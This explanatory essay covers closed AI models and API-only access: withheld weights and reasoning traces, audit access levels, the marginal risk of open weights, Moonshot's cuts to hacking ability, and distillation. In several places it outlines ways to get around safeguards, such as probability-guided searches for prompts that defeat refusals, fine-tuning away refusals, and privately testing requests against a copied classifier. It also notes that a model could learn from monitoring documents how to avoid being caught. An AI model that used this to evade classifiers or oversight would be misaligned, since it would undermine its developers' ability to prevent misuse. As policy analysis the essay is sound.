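# Closed AI models and API-only access: safety, commercial control and scientific reproducibility

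## What do AI developers keep back, and what can an outsider do through an API?

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, are not available to the public. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets others use it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API). With an API, a customer's program sends text to the developer's computers and receives text in return. OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all offer their leading models this way. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, inspect it and change it.

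*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes closed access as a licensing model in which customers pay by subscription or by use and receive only text. They get no information about the architecture, training procedure or training data, and they cannot inspect the model's internal workings. The paper points out that the most powerful and most risky models are also the hardest to analyse. Developers say closed access helps prevent misuse and protects their business. Critics answer that nobody can repeat the resulting research or check the safety claims. The strength of these arguments depends largely on which part of the system is withheld, because a company can publish some parts and withhold others.

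### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI made an early and much-discussed decision to hold back a language model. It announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version, citing fears that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November 2019. GPT-2 now comes with an MIT licence, which, as La Malfa and colleagues explain, lets users copy, modify and sell the software.

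When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and offered an API instead. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early example of structured access, which means letting people use a model under technical and contractual limits without giving them a copy. OpenAI approved users individually, and developers who wanted to build an application on GPT-3 had to meet the company's safety standards. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was motivated partly by commercial factors and partly by concern that people could use an open model to mass-produce disinformation.

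OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's weights in 2019. It later withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper explaining how it built the model. The technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety.

### One request, step by step

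When someone asks a chat app built on a closed model which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the app puts a system prompt before the question. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, about what the assistant is and how it should behave. The user does not normally see it.

Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *System prompts* gives the core prompt for its website and apps, but only the version for some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic also keeps older prompts online, so the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) could compare those for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* describes the long new passage he found, which forbids reproducing lyrics and poems.

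Willison also found gaps in what Anthropic publishes. The company doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, two of its other products. Fable 5.1 could describe detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation, although the published prompt no longer mentions them. When Willison asked where the rules came from, the model replied that the core prompt is followed by further blocks of instructions covering memory, web search and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, since it could be made up. But Willison had noted in an earlier post that the published text omits the descriptions of the tools Anthropic gives the model, so the public certainly doesn't see everything the model is given. None of this applies to developers who use the API, because they write their own system prompts.

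An input classifier, a program that looks for forbidden requests, may then check the question. If the question passes, the user sees no sign of the check. The company may also route the question to another model. Samaa TV reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 redirects certain sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a more permissive product for cybersecurity professionals. Products and sets of weights therefore do not always match one to one.

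*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, lists other settings that a company can change while the model stays the same, including search sources, tool access, memory, rate limits and the thresholds for monitoring alerts. The company can change them for only some users or at certain times of day. An outsider who gets two different answers to the same question has little hope of telling which part of the system changed.

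The model then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token and usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. Training to refuse harmful requests affects the output at this stage through the model's weights, and there is no separate part that anyone could inspect or switch off.

Most leading models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it, the model tries approaches and checks intermediate results. For the question about cleaners, the trace might go through several products and the gases they give off. It can be much longer than the answer. Customers cannot turn reasoning off on some models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

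Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not return the raw reasoning trace, and their guides to the thinking feature describe nearly the same design. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers models up to Gemini 3.5, while Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's guide cover those companies' current models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Not returned | Not returned under any setting | Not returned |
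| Default on current models | No summary | Empty field where the reasoning would be | Final answer only |
| Summary on request | Yes, though the newest models may require the customer to verify its organisation first | Yes, written by a different model | Yes |
| Encrypted copy of the reasoning | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| What the customer pays for | The full trace | The full trace | The full trace |

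To continue a conversation, the customer's program sends the encrypted copy back with the next question, and the company's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The customer holds the copy but cannot read it. Asking the model for the reasoning may not work either, since some Claude models refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, a refusal Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI removes the encrypted reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to a different family of models or to another organisation's account. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

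These restrictions came in stages. As late as October 2025, Anthropic still returned the full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. Customers who needed the full text from the newer Claude 4 models had to contact its sales team, an option meant only for "rare cases".

Once the model has written its answer, an output classifier may check it. OpenAI's sample code for developers distinguishes a reply cut off for length from one that "the content filter" interrupted, so the customer's program can detect that a filter stepped in. Whoever built the app decides whether to tell the person with the cleaning question. If the answer passes, it appears on the screen, and the program also receives a count of the tokens used, including the hidden ones. A company that hosts a model can also monitor how customers use it and later shut out those who break its rules.

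### Four levels of access

Researchers classify outsiders' access to AI models using terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest definitions.

With black-box access, a person can design inputs, send them to a model and study the outputs. A tester can, for example, put a few thousand questions to the model and score the answers. Casper and colleagues stress that this access does not let the tester study one component apart from the rest. The tester therefore cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter.

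Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. An outsider running an automated search for a prompt that defeats the model's refusals can use these probabilities to measure whether each attempt came closer than the last, even when the model still refuses.

White-box access means access to a model's weights and all its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works. Someone with this access can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on new examples, to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also define a "de facto" white-box level, at which an outsider can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this level allows everything that full white-box access does except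 copying. That exception matters because companies fear losing a copy of the model most.

Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It lets an investigator trace a fault in the model's behaviour to a dataset or a training decision. The weights do not provide this material, and an investigator could have much of it without access to the model.

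Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues also class reasoning traces and raw word scores as grey-box material in their glossary, but include both in an audit level they call black-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, relies less on terminology and measures access by how close an outsider comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. By that measure, an ordinary API customer in late 2026 has close to the weakest access, with outputs, token counts and an optional summary of the reasoning.

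### The parts of a system and who can see them

Brundage and colleagues use the levels of access to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. An AAL-1 audit examines one system over a few weeks to a few months, mainly through an API, with extras such as several versions of the model. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. AAL-3 lasts several years and includes white-box access, and AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to detect active deception by the company. When they wrote, in January 2026, only AAL-1 was feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible within months if companies invested in it, and were unsure about AAL-3 and AAL-4.

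The table below places the main safety-relevant components on that scale. The last column shows what an auditor would get under the proposal, which is more than most auditors get now.

| Component | What it does | What an API customer sees | What an auditor would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned; a copy is enough to run and alter it | Outputs only | White-box access from AAL-3 |
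| Training data | The material from which the model learned | Nothing directly | Subsets at AAL-2, more from AAL-3 |
| Reward models | Score answers during training, so that training favours some answers over others | Only the effect on the answers | No entry of their own; documents on training procedures come closest |
| Behaviour specification | Sets out how the company wants the model to behave; a company can publish it and release nothing else | Only the resulting behaviour, unless the company publishes the document | No entry of its own |
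| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions for a product | The customer's own prompt; Anthropic also publishes part of the prompt for its consumer apps | An entry under "model specifications", at no stated level |
| Classifiers | Screen inputs and outputs for forbidden material | In some cases, a notice that a filter intervened | The power to switch them off at AAL-1 and to examine them at AAL-2 |
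| Raw reasoning trace | Records the model's working towards an answer | A summary, on request | The trace, from AAL-1 |
| Helpful-only version | Answers every request, and so shows what the model can do without its refusals | The ordinary version | An entry under "low-mitigation" variants; removal of all safeguards at AAL-2 |
| Probes and other interpretability tools | Read the activations for signs of particular concepts or behaviour | Nothing, since they need the activations | Some model internals at AAL-2, full interpretability research at AAL-3 |

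Fewer than half of the entries in Brundage and colleagues' full list are parts of an AI system or technical records about one. The rest include board minutes, approval emails, user complaints and interviews with the staff who run a process. They include this much because a company has many models at once, including research models and internal tools that the public never sees, so a clean result for the best-known product can be correct and still mislead about the company.

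They say outsiders can see little of how developers currently build, test and safeguard their systems. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives outsiders more access, it is usually under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Release as a range

The usual division of models into open and closed hides most of these choices. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, proposed a "gradient of release", a spectrum from fully closed to fully open on which a developer places a system and its components. A company may use a model only internally, release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or offer it through an API to approved customers, as with GPT-3.

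A more open approach is to let people download a model's weights but restrict how they use them. La Malfa and colleagues describe how people had to request the weights of Meta's LLaMA, under a licence that forbade using its output to train other models. BLOOM, an openly released language model, came with its source code and training instructions, but its licence still rules out certain harmful uses.

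A single company can take several of these positions at once. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can read its raw reasoning. But in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who host the model, OpenAI says that "our hosted models will not offer this feature for the time being".

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a detailed account of release leaves out something important, because very few people may be able to use a component that is available to everyone. It divides access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the component), technical usability (whether they have the skills and interface to use it) and utility (whether it is good enough in their language and for their task).

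Their comparison of four models from early 2025 illustrates the first of these. Running a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or roughly $200,000 before the cost of servers. At full precision and with the longest inputs the model accepts, it took twelve chips, or about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from China, needed about $256,000 in chips. Nobody outside OpenAI could run GPT-4 at any price, but anyone with an account could use it for $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output.

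A small university group with a few questions to ask could therefore find the closed model easier to access. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of closed models, since open-weight models are also sold through APIs. Solaiman and colleagues list Llama at $5 and $16. A group that pays for its own hardware also gets a version of the model that stays the same for as long as it keeps the file, which no API offers at any price.

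### Safety, commercial control and reproducibility

Shevlane argues for keeping a model's weights on the developer's server, starting from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Once the weights are released, people can copy them and pass them on, and the developer cannot take them back. A developer also cannot publish just enough of a model to allow only good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could use the full model, and those who could not replace the code could not use it at all. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information, so the developer can check requests, watch for abuse and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

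Keeping a model behind an API also protects the developer's business. La Malfa and colleagues observe that a firm with better technology but less computing power than its rivals could quickly lose its lead by publishing its model's code, because richer competitors would put the code to use faster. They also note that experiments on a hosted model are hard to repeat because the provider continuously updates it, retires old versions (possibly at short notice), offers few settings to control, and runs it in a way that gives different answers to identical inputs.

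Keeping weights on a server therefore tends to serve both safety, as developers conceive it, and commercial control, while making research harder to reproduce. Publishing the weights gives researchers a stable object to study, but the developer can no longer monitor use or revoke access. The trade-off differs between components of a system. Shevlane favours restricting access to dangerous capabilities but holds that blanket secrecy will usually be unnecessary, because some facts about a system are little help to someone who wants to copy or modify it but very valuable to everyone else. For example, Shevlane suggests letting academic researchers run interpretability tests on a private model, so that they learn how it works without holding the weights.

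## Does keeping model components secret prevent harm?

Shevlane's case for structured access is mainly about weights. Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for the rules a developer might want to impose on a model, such as a rule against using it for spam. The developer can build these into the model by training it to refuse, or into the access procedure by vetting customers. Neither helps much if users can remove the controls, so the developer also needs "modification and reproduction controls", which keep users from altering the model or building their own version without the rules.

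Publishing the weights gives up both kinds of control. Someone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, or teach it an ability that the developer deliberately left out. They can do this on their own computers, where the developer can't see it. A released model also can't be recalled. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the argument, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often learn how a technology affects society only when it is too late to undo the effects. This matters because developers are poor at forecasting what people will do with a model, and hosting it lets them correct course when they are wrong.

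A developer that hosts its model can set rules that would be hard to write into software. For GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it forbade (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor use to enforce these rules, cap the number of requests and change the rules later. Shevlane describes a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The company building it adds a few sample exchanges above each user's question, including one in which the bot declines to discuss politics. OpenAI receives the whole text, so it could notice if the company later dropped the restriction. A host can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic does by limiting its Mythos models to approved organisations.

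Shevlane reviews several attempts to build similar restrictions into models that people download. One makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining ruins it, and another encrypts the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. Shevlane nonetheless calls local control an uphill struggle, because the software runs on a machine that the user controls.

This argument shows that a developer can intervene, but not that it will, or that it will choose well. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling access, and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane adds that releasing the weights would not give the public that power either, because each person could use the model as they liked but would have no say over how anyone else used it. Outside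 rule-setting is a fair answer to the question of who should decide, but it did not exist for GPT-3, where OpenAI made the decisions itself.

Hosting also lets more people use a model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a well-designed chat window helps malicious users with little technical skill as much as it helps everyone else, and that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to generate malicious code. Running a large open-weight model takes expertise and expensive hardware, although people can rent the hardware. So a closed model may have many more potential abusers than an open-weight one. The provider supervises all of them to some degree, and the benefit of hosting depends on how well it does this.

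### What disclosure would give an attacker

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights. An attacker with a copy has the model's full ability, can remove its refusals, and can use it out of the developer's sight. No other component gives an attacker all of that. But secrecy protects the weights only until someone steals them. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. Keeping a model on the developer's servers also does not prevent others from distilling it.

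Keeping the classifier that screens requests secret gives the defender a real advantage. An attacker with a copy could privately test disguised requests against it as many times as they liked and measure how close each one came to passing. Without a copy, they have to make every attempt through an account that the developer can monitor and close. This justifies keeping the trained classifier and its exact thresholds private. It is a much weaker reason to hide what the classifier is for, which subjects it covers, or how often it blocks harmless questions. An attacker can learn most of this from a handful of refused requests, while customers and researchers need it to interpret the system's behaviour.

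Publishing a system prompt shows attackers its exact wording and perhaps the names of the model's tools, which could help someone persuade the model to break a rule. But the prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, and the model may repeat it to a user who asks in the right way, so developers cannot count on it staying secret. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for programmers, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. A prompt that would be dangerous to publish, for example because it contains a password, is already badly designed. Anthropic publishes its core prompts, which suggests that it does not think keeping them secret would provide much protection.

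Secrecy is hardest to defend for a behaviour specification. Someone who wants help with malware already knows that the model is supposed to refuse, and reading the specification does not help them get around the refusal. Other readers gain a good deal from it. If a model declines to discuss the dose of a common medicine, for example, a doctor can check whether the company intended the refusal or the model made a mistake. Very detailed annexes may be an exception, because a list of exactly which questions about a pathogen count as dangerous could guide someone seeking to cause harm. The company can remove such a list and publish the rest.

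A probe is almost useless to an attacker without the model's weights. To test a request against the probe, they would need the activations that the request produces, and they cannot compute those without the weights. Someone who does have the weights can run the model without the probe. Disclosing the probe becomes a serious problem when a company uses it to guard a hosted open-weight model, because an attacker with both the weights and the probe could test requests privately before sending them to the hosted service.

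Another argument for discretion about probes treats the model itself as a possible adversary. A future model exposed to a detailed account of how its developer monitors it might learn what to avoid. Developers can partly reduce this risk by keeping such documents out of their training data, which is a narrower measure than withholding them from researchers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many security engineers dislike any defence that works only while its design stays hidden. They usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer who in 1883 listed requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, needs to stay secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that many people have to know how an army's cipher works, that the enemy will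 eventually capture a codebook or a clerk, and that a key is easier to replace than a whole system. Later cryptographers added that public designs tend to be better because outsiders find the flaws.

Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle counts against hiding how a company's safeguards work, and against relying on any safeguard that would fail if people understood it. It does not require a company to publish everything. It is hard to decide which part of an AI system corresponds to the cryptographic key. Like a key, weights are kept secret, but they are expensive to change after a theft, and the stolen copy still works. A classifier's exact parameters and thresholds are more like a key, since the company can retrain and replace the classifier without telling anyone.

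A good modern cipher stays secure even when the attacker knows every detail except the key, and cryptographers have decades of failed attacks to support their confidence in it. Nobody has built a classifier for harmful text that inspires similar confidence against an attacker who holds a full copy. Until someone does, hiding the classifier's parameters delays attackers and makes each attempt harder, much as banks keep the details of their fraud detection private because fraudsters would adapt to them. This secrecy is reasonable as one of several safeguards. It becomes a problem when the company also keeps outside researchers from testing the classifier, because attackers will test it anyway and will not report what they find.

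Developers already publish a fair amount about their safeguards. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which specifies how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has since published revisions. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both documents are in the public domain, so anyone may copy them. In January 2025 Anthropic also described how it trains classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content but kept the trained classifiers secret, which is close to Kerckhoffs's division between a public design and a secret key.

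Some companies have released classifiers that anyone can download. Meta published Llama Guard, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, in December 2023, and Google followed with ShieldGemma in 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a policy written by the customer. OpenAI described it as an open version of an approach it uses internally. These releases save people who run open-weight models or build their own products from having to train a filter from scratch. They are weaker evidence that a company could safely publish the exact filter it uses on its most capable model, because a company that releases a general-purpose classifier can still use a different one for its own service and keep it secret.

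### Marginal risk

Even for weights, how much harm secrecy prevents depends on what an attacker could do without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including search engines, ordinary software and public models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add, based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst names a specific threat, such as phishing emails aimed at one person, and works out how much of it there would be without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor, Bommasani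 and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with these steps, they found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Some disagreements arose because researchers examined different steps and made different assumptions. Those studies concerned much weaker models than today's, so the method remains more useful than any reassurance drawn from the findings.

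The answer depends heavily on what a release is compared with. Suppose developers release ten open-weight models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each release adds little risk beyond its predecessor's, but the ten together may add a great deal. A developer who considers only the risk added by the next release will therefore never find a reason to stop. Comparing a release with a world without AI is the opposite mistake, because it attributes to the new model everything its predecessors already made possible.

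An example with invented numbers shows how the benefit of withholding weights shrinks. Suppose criminals attempt one type of cyberattack 1,000 times a month. With the weights of a new closed model, they would succeed in 10% of attempts, or 100. With the best open-weight model available on launch day, they succeed in 4%, or 40. Open-weight models then improve steadily and match the closed model after six months. Assume for now that the closed model's hosted safeguards stop all misuse.

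| Months after launch (invented figures) | Successful attacks a month if the weights are public | Successful attacks a month if the weights stay private | Attacks a month that withholding prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Withholding prevents about 180 attacks over the six months. If open-weight models improve at the same pace but are only three months behind, they already allow 70 attacks a month on launch day, so withholding prevents 30 a month at first and none after three months, or 45 in total. Halving the lag cuts the benefit to a quarter, because the protection is smaller at the start and ends sooner. In general, withholding one model prevents *gL*²/2 attacks, where *L* is the lag in months and *g* is the number of successful attacks a month that each month of progress adds (10 in this example). A developer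 that withholds every new model keeps the public *L* months behind indefinitely, which prevents *gL* attacks a month, or 60 with a six-month lag and 30 with a three-month lag.

The assumption of perfect safeguards matters less than it might seem. If the hosted model's safeguards failed half the time, criminals could carry out 50 attacks a month through the API, but after one month the best open-weight model would allow just as many. Under these assumptions, the safeguards need only make the hosted model less useful for crime than the best open-weight model. That is much harder when the hosted model is far more capable.

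Real abilities do not improve this smoothly. A model may be no help with an attack until one release makes it easy, and the harm from a single disaster cannot be added up month by month like thefts. The example also leaves out defenders, who can use a few months' delay to fix vulnerable software and who benefit from good models themselves. The value of a short delay therefore depends a lot on whether anyone uses it well.

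### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models lag closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to track models over time. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

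On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

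The lag between open-weight and closed models did not narrow steadily across earlier releases. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 at 130, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at 95. The lag has varied between roughly two and six months. Open-weight models do catch up with a given closed model, but closed models keep improving too.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, the first based mostly on tests with private questions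 or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models went from 3 points to 12. Scores on public tests therefore probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. One likely reason is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling those tests.

Misuse depends on the specific abilities an attacker needs, so general capability is also the wrong measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an Epoch AI index of cyber capability. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag is right, withholding weights delays hackers considerably longer than Raschka's 64 or 93 days.

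However, GLM-5.3 can already turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026. The fixes were public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. No company can prevent this attack by keeping its own weights private, since the attacker doesn't need them. The marginal risk of releasing a stronger model comes from what attackers could do with it that they can't do with GLM-5.3, or could do much more cheaply than with GLM-5.3.

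All these measurements omit unreleased models, and Raschka mentions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. The gap between open-weight models and the best existing closed models is therefore probably wider than the published figures.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Moonshot tried a different way to limit misuse with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because it planned to publish the weights, it could not rely on monitoring or on filters that users could switch off, so it tried to make the model itself less useful to hackers. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for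 success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

The company then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

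| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Most of the new hacking ability survived, presumably because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as writing and repairing one. Removing much more of it might also make the model worse at programming.

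Moonshot defended the release by saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company also argued that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. According to Maier, it said that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

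This is a marginal-risk argument, but closed models are a doubtful baseline for it, because their safeguards deny attackers some of the models' capabilities, while people can remove an open-weight model's refusals. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a more useful comparison because its weights were already public. On this test, the released K3.1 Pro adds nothing to what an attacker could already download, whereas the version without the cuts would have raised the highest open-weight score by almost five points. The cuts therefore reduced the marginal risk, although the released model is still very good at hacking. However, if a series of developers all followed the same rule, the baseline would keep rising.

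Removing knowledge has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and a little retraining can restore its use. If the model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more work. Shevlane's warning still applies, because anyone with the weights can try this, and Moonshot cannot see them do it. Removing knowledge also doesn't require hosting, so a closed developer could do it too and still have some protection if a thief took the weights.

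### Anthropic's release pause

Hosted safeguards also fail, and users have repeatedly obtained material that developers meant to block. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, links the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons to the safeguards that developers build and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining, which concerns a model that Anthropic has yet to train.

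The episode supports Shevlane's account of what hosting makes possible. Anthropic could hold its new models back after finding a weakness, and it can keep changing the filters after release. Moonshot had only until 4 November to get its safeguards right. But the pause also shows that secrecy achieves little by itself. Anthropic's weights were private, yet the company judged that it could not safely offer the models to the public, because customers can misuse a model with weak filters without having its weights.

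Competition limits how long such a pause can last. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A long pause by one company could use up much of that lead. It would also distort public measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that people can use, so if Anthropic and its rivals held back their best systems, open-weight models would seem to catch up even while the companies' private models pulled further ahead.

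## How much of the secrecy protects the business?

A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to earn the money back before rivals can sell the same thing. Keeping the weights private helps because only the developer and its chosen partners can run the model, so the developer sets the price. If anyone could download the weights, other firms could host the model and charge little more than the cost of running it, as several already do with Llama.

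A training method can be worth as much to a rival as the weights, because the rival can use it to train its next model. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects such knowledge only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and gains economic value from the secrecy. A company that publishes its method permanently loses that protection. The Act also allows reverse engineering, so a company that sells access to a model can't rely on trade secret law to stop customers from learning what they can from its outputs.

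Developers therefore also rely on contracts. OpenAI's terms of use give customers ownership of the output but prohibit them from using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic and Google impose similar bans. These clauses apply to any competitor, however careful it is about safety, and can also restrict a safety researcher who trains a small model on the outputs.

In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it left out details of the model because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but it didn't explain which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge the week the report came out that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Some omissions fit one reason much better than the other. Knowing how much computing power went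 into GPT-4 would have helped a rival plan its budget, but it is hard to see how it would have helped a scammer. Secrecy about training data also has a legal use, because it makes it harder for copyright holders to find out whether a company used their work.

### How distillation works

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights or training method through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covert copying that often breaks the teacher's terms of use. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) is a short guide to the practice.

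Suppose a company wants its model to become better at fixing bugs. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, sends each one to the teacher through an API, and runs the repaired programs to see which of them work. It throws away the failures and trains the student on the rest. For a program *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

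−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is large when the teacher's text surprises the student, and it would reach zero if the student predicted every token with certainty. Often a round of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student attempts new problems and a grader scores the results. The teacher can do the grading too.

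A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs. An API customer usually has only the text and has to make up for this by collecting more of it.

Reasoning traces make the text much more useful for training a student model. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, a student trained on the answer alone has a few tokens to imitate and learns nothing about how to get there. A 3,000-token trace adds 3,000 predictions to learn from, and it includes the approaches the teacher tried and the mistakes it caught. The student can then write similar steps for new problems.

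In January 2025, DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training a mid-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples from its own DeepSeek-R1, most of them with reasoning. The student model scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek gave the same starting model reinforcement learning instead. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI later compared exact traces with summaries, and that student models learned coding and defensive security work better from the exact traces. Hiding the trace therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it, since a rival can still train on answers and summaries.

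### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

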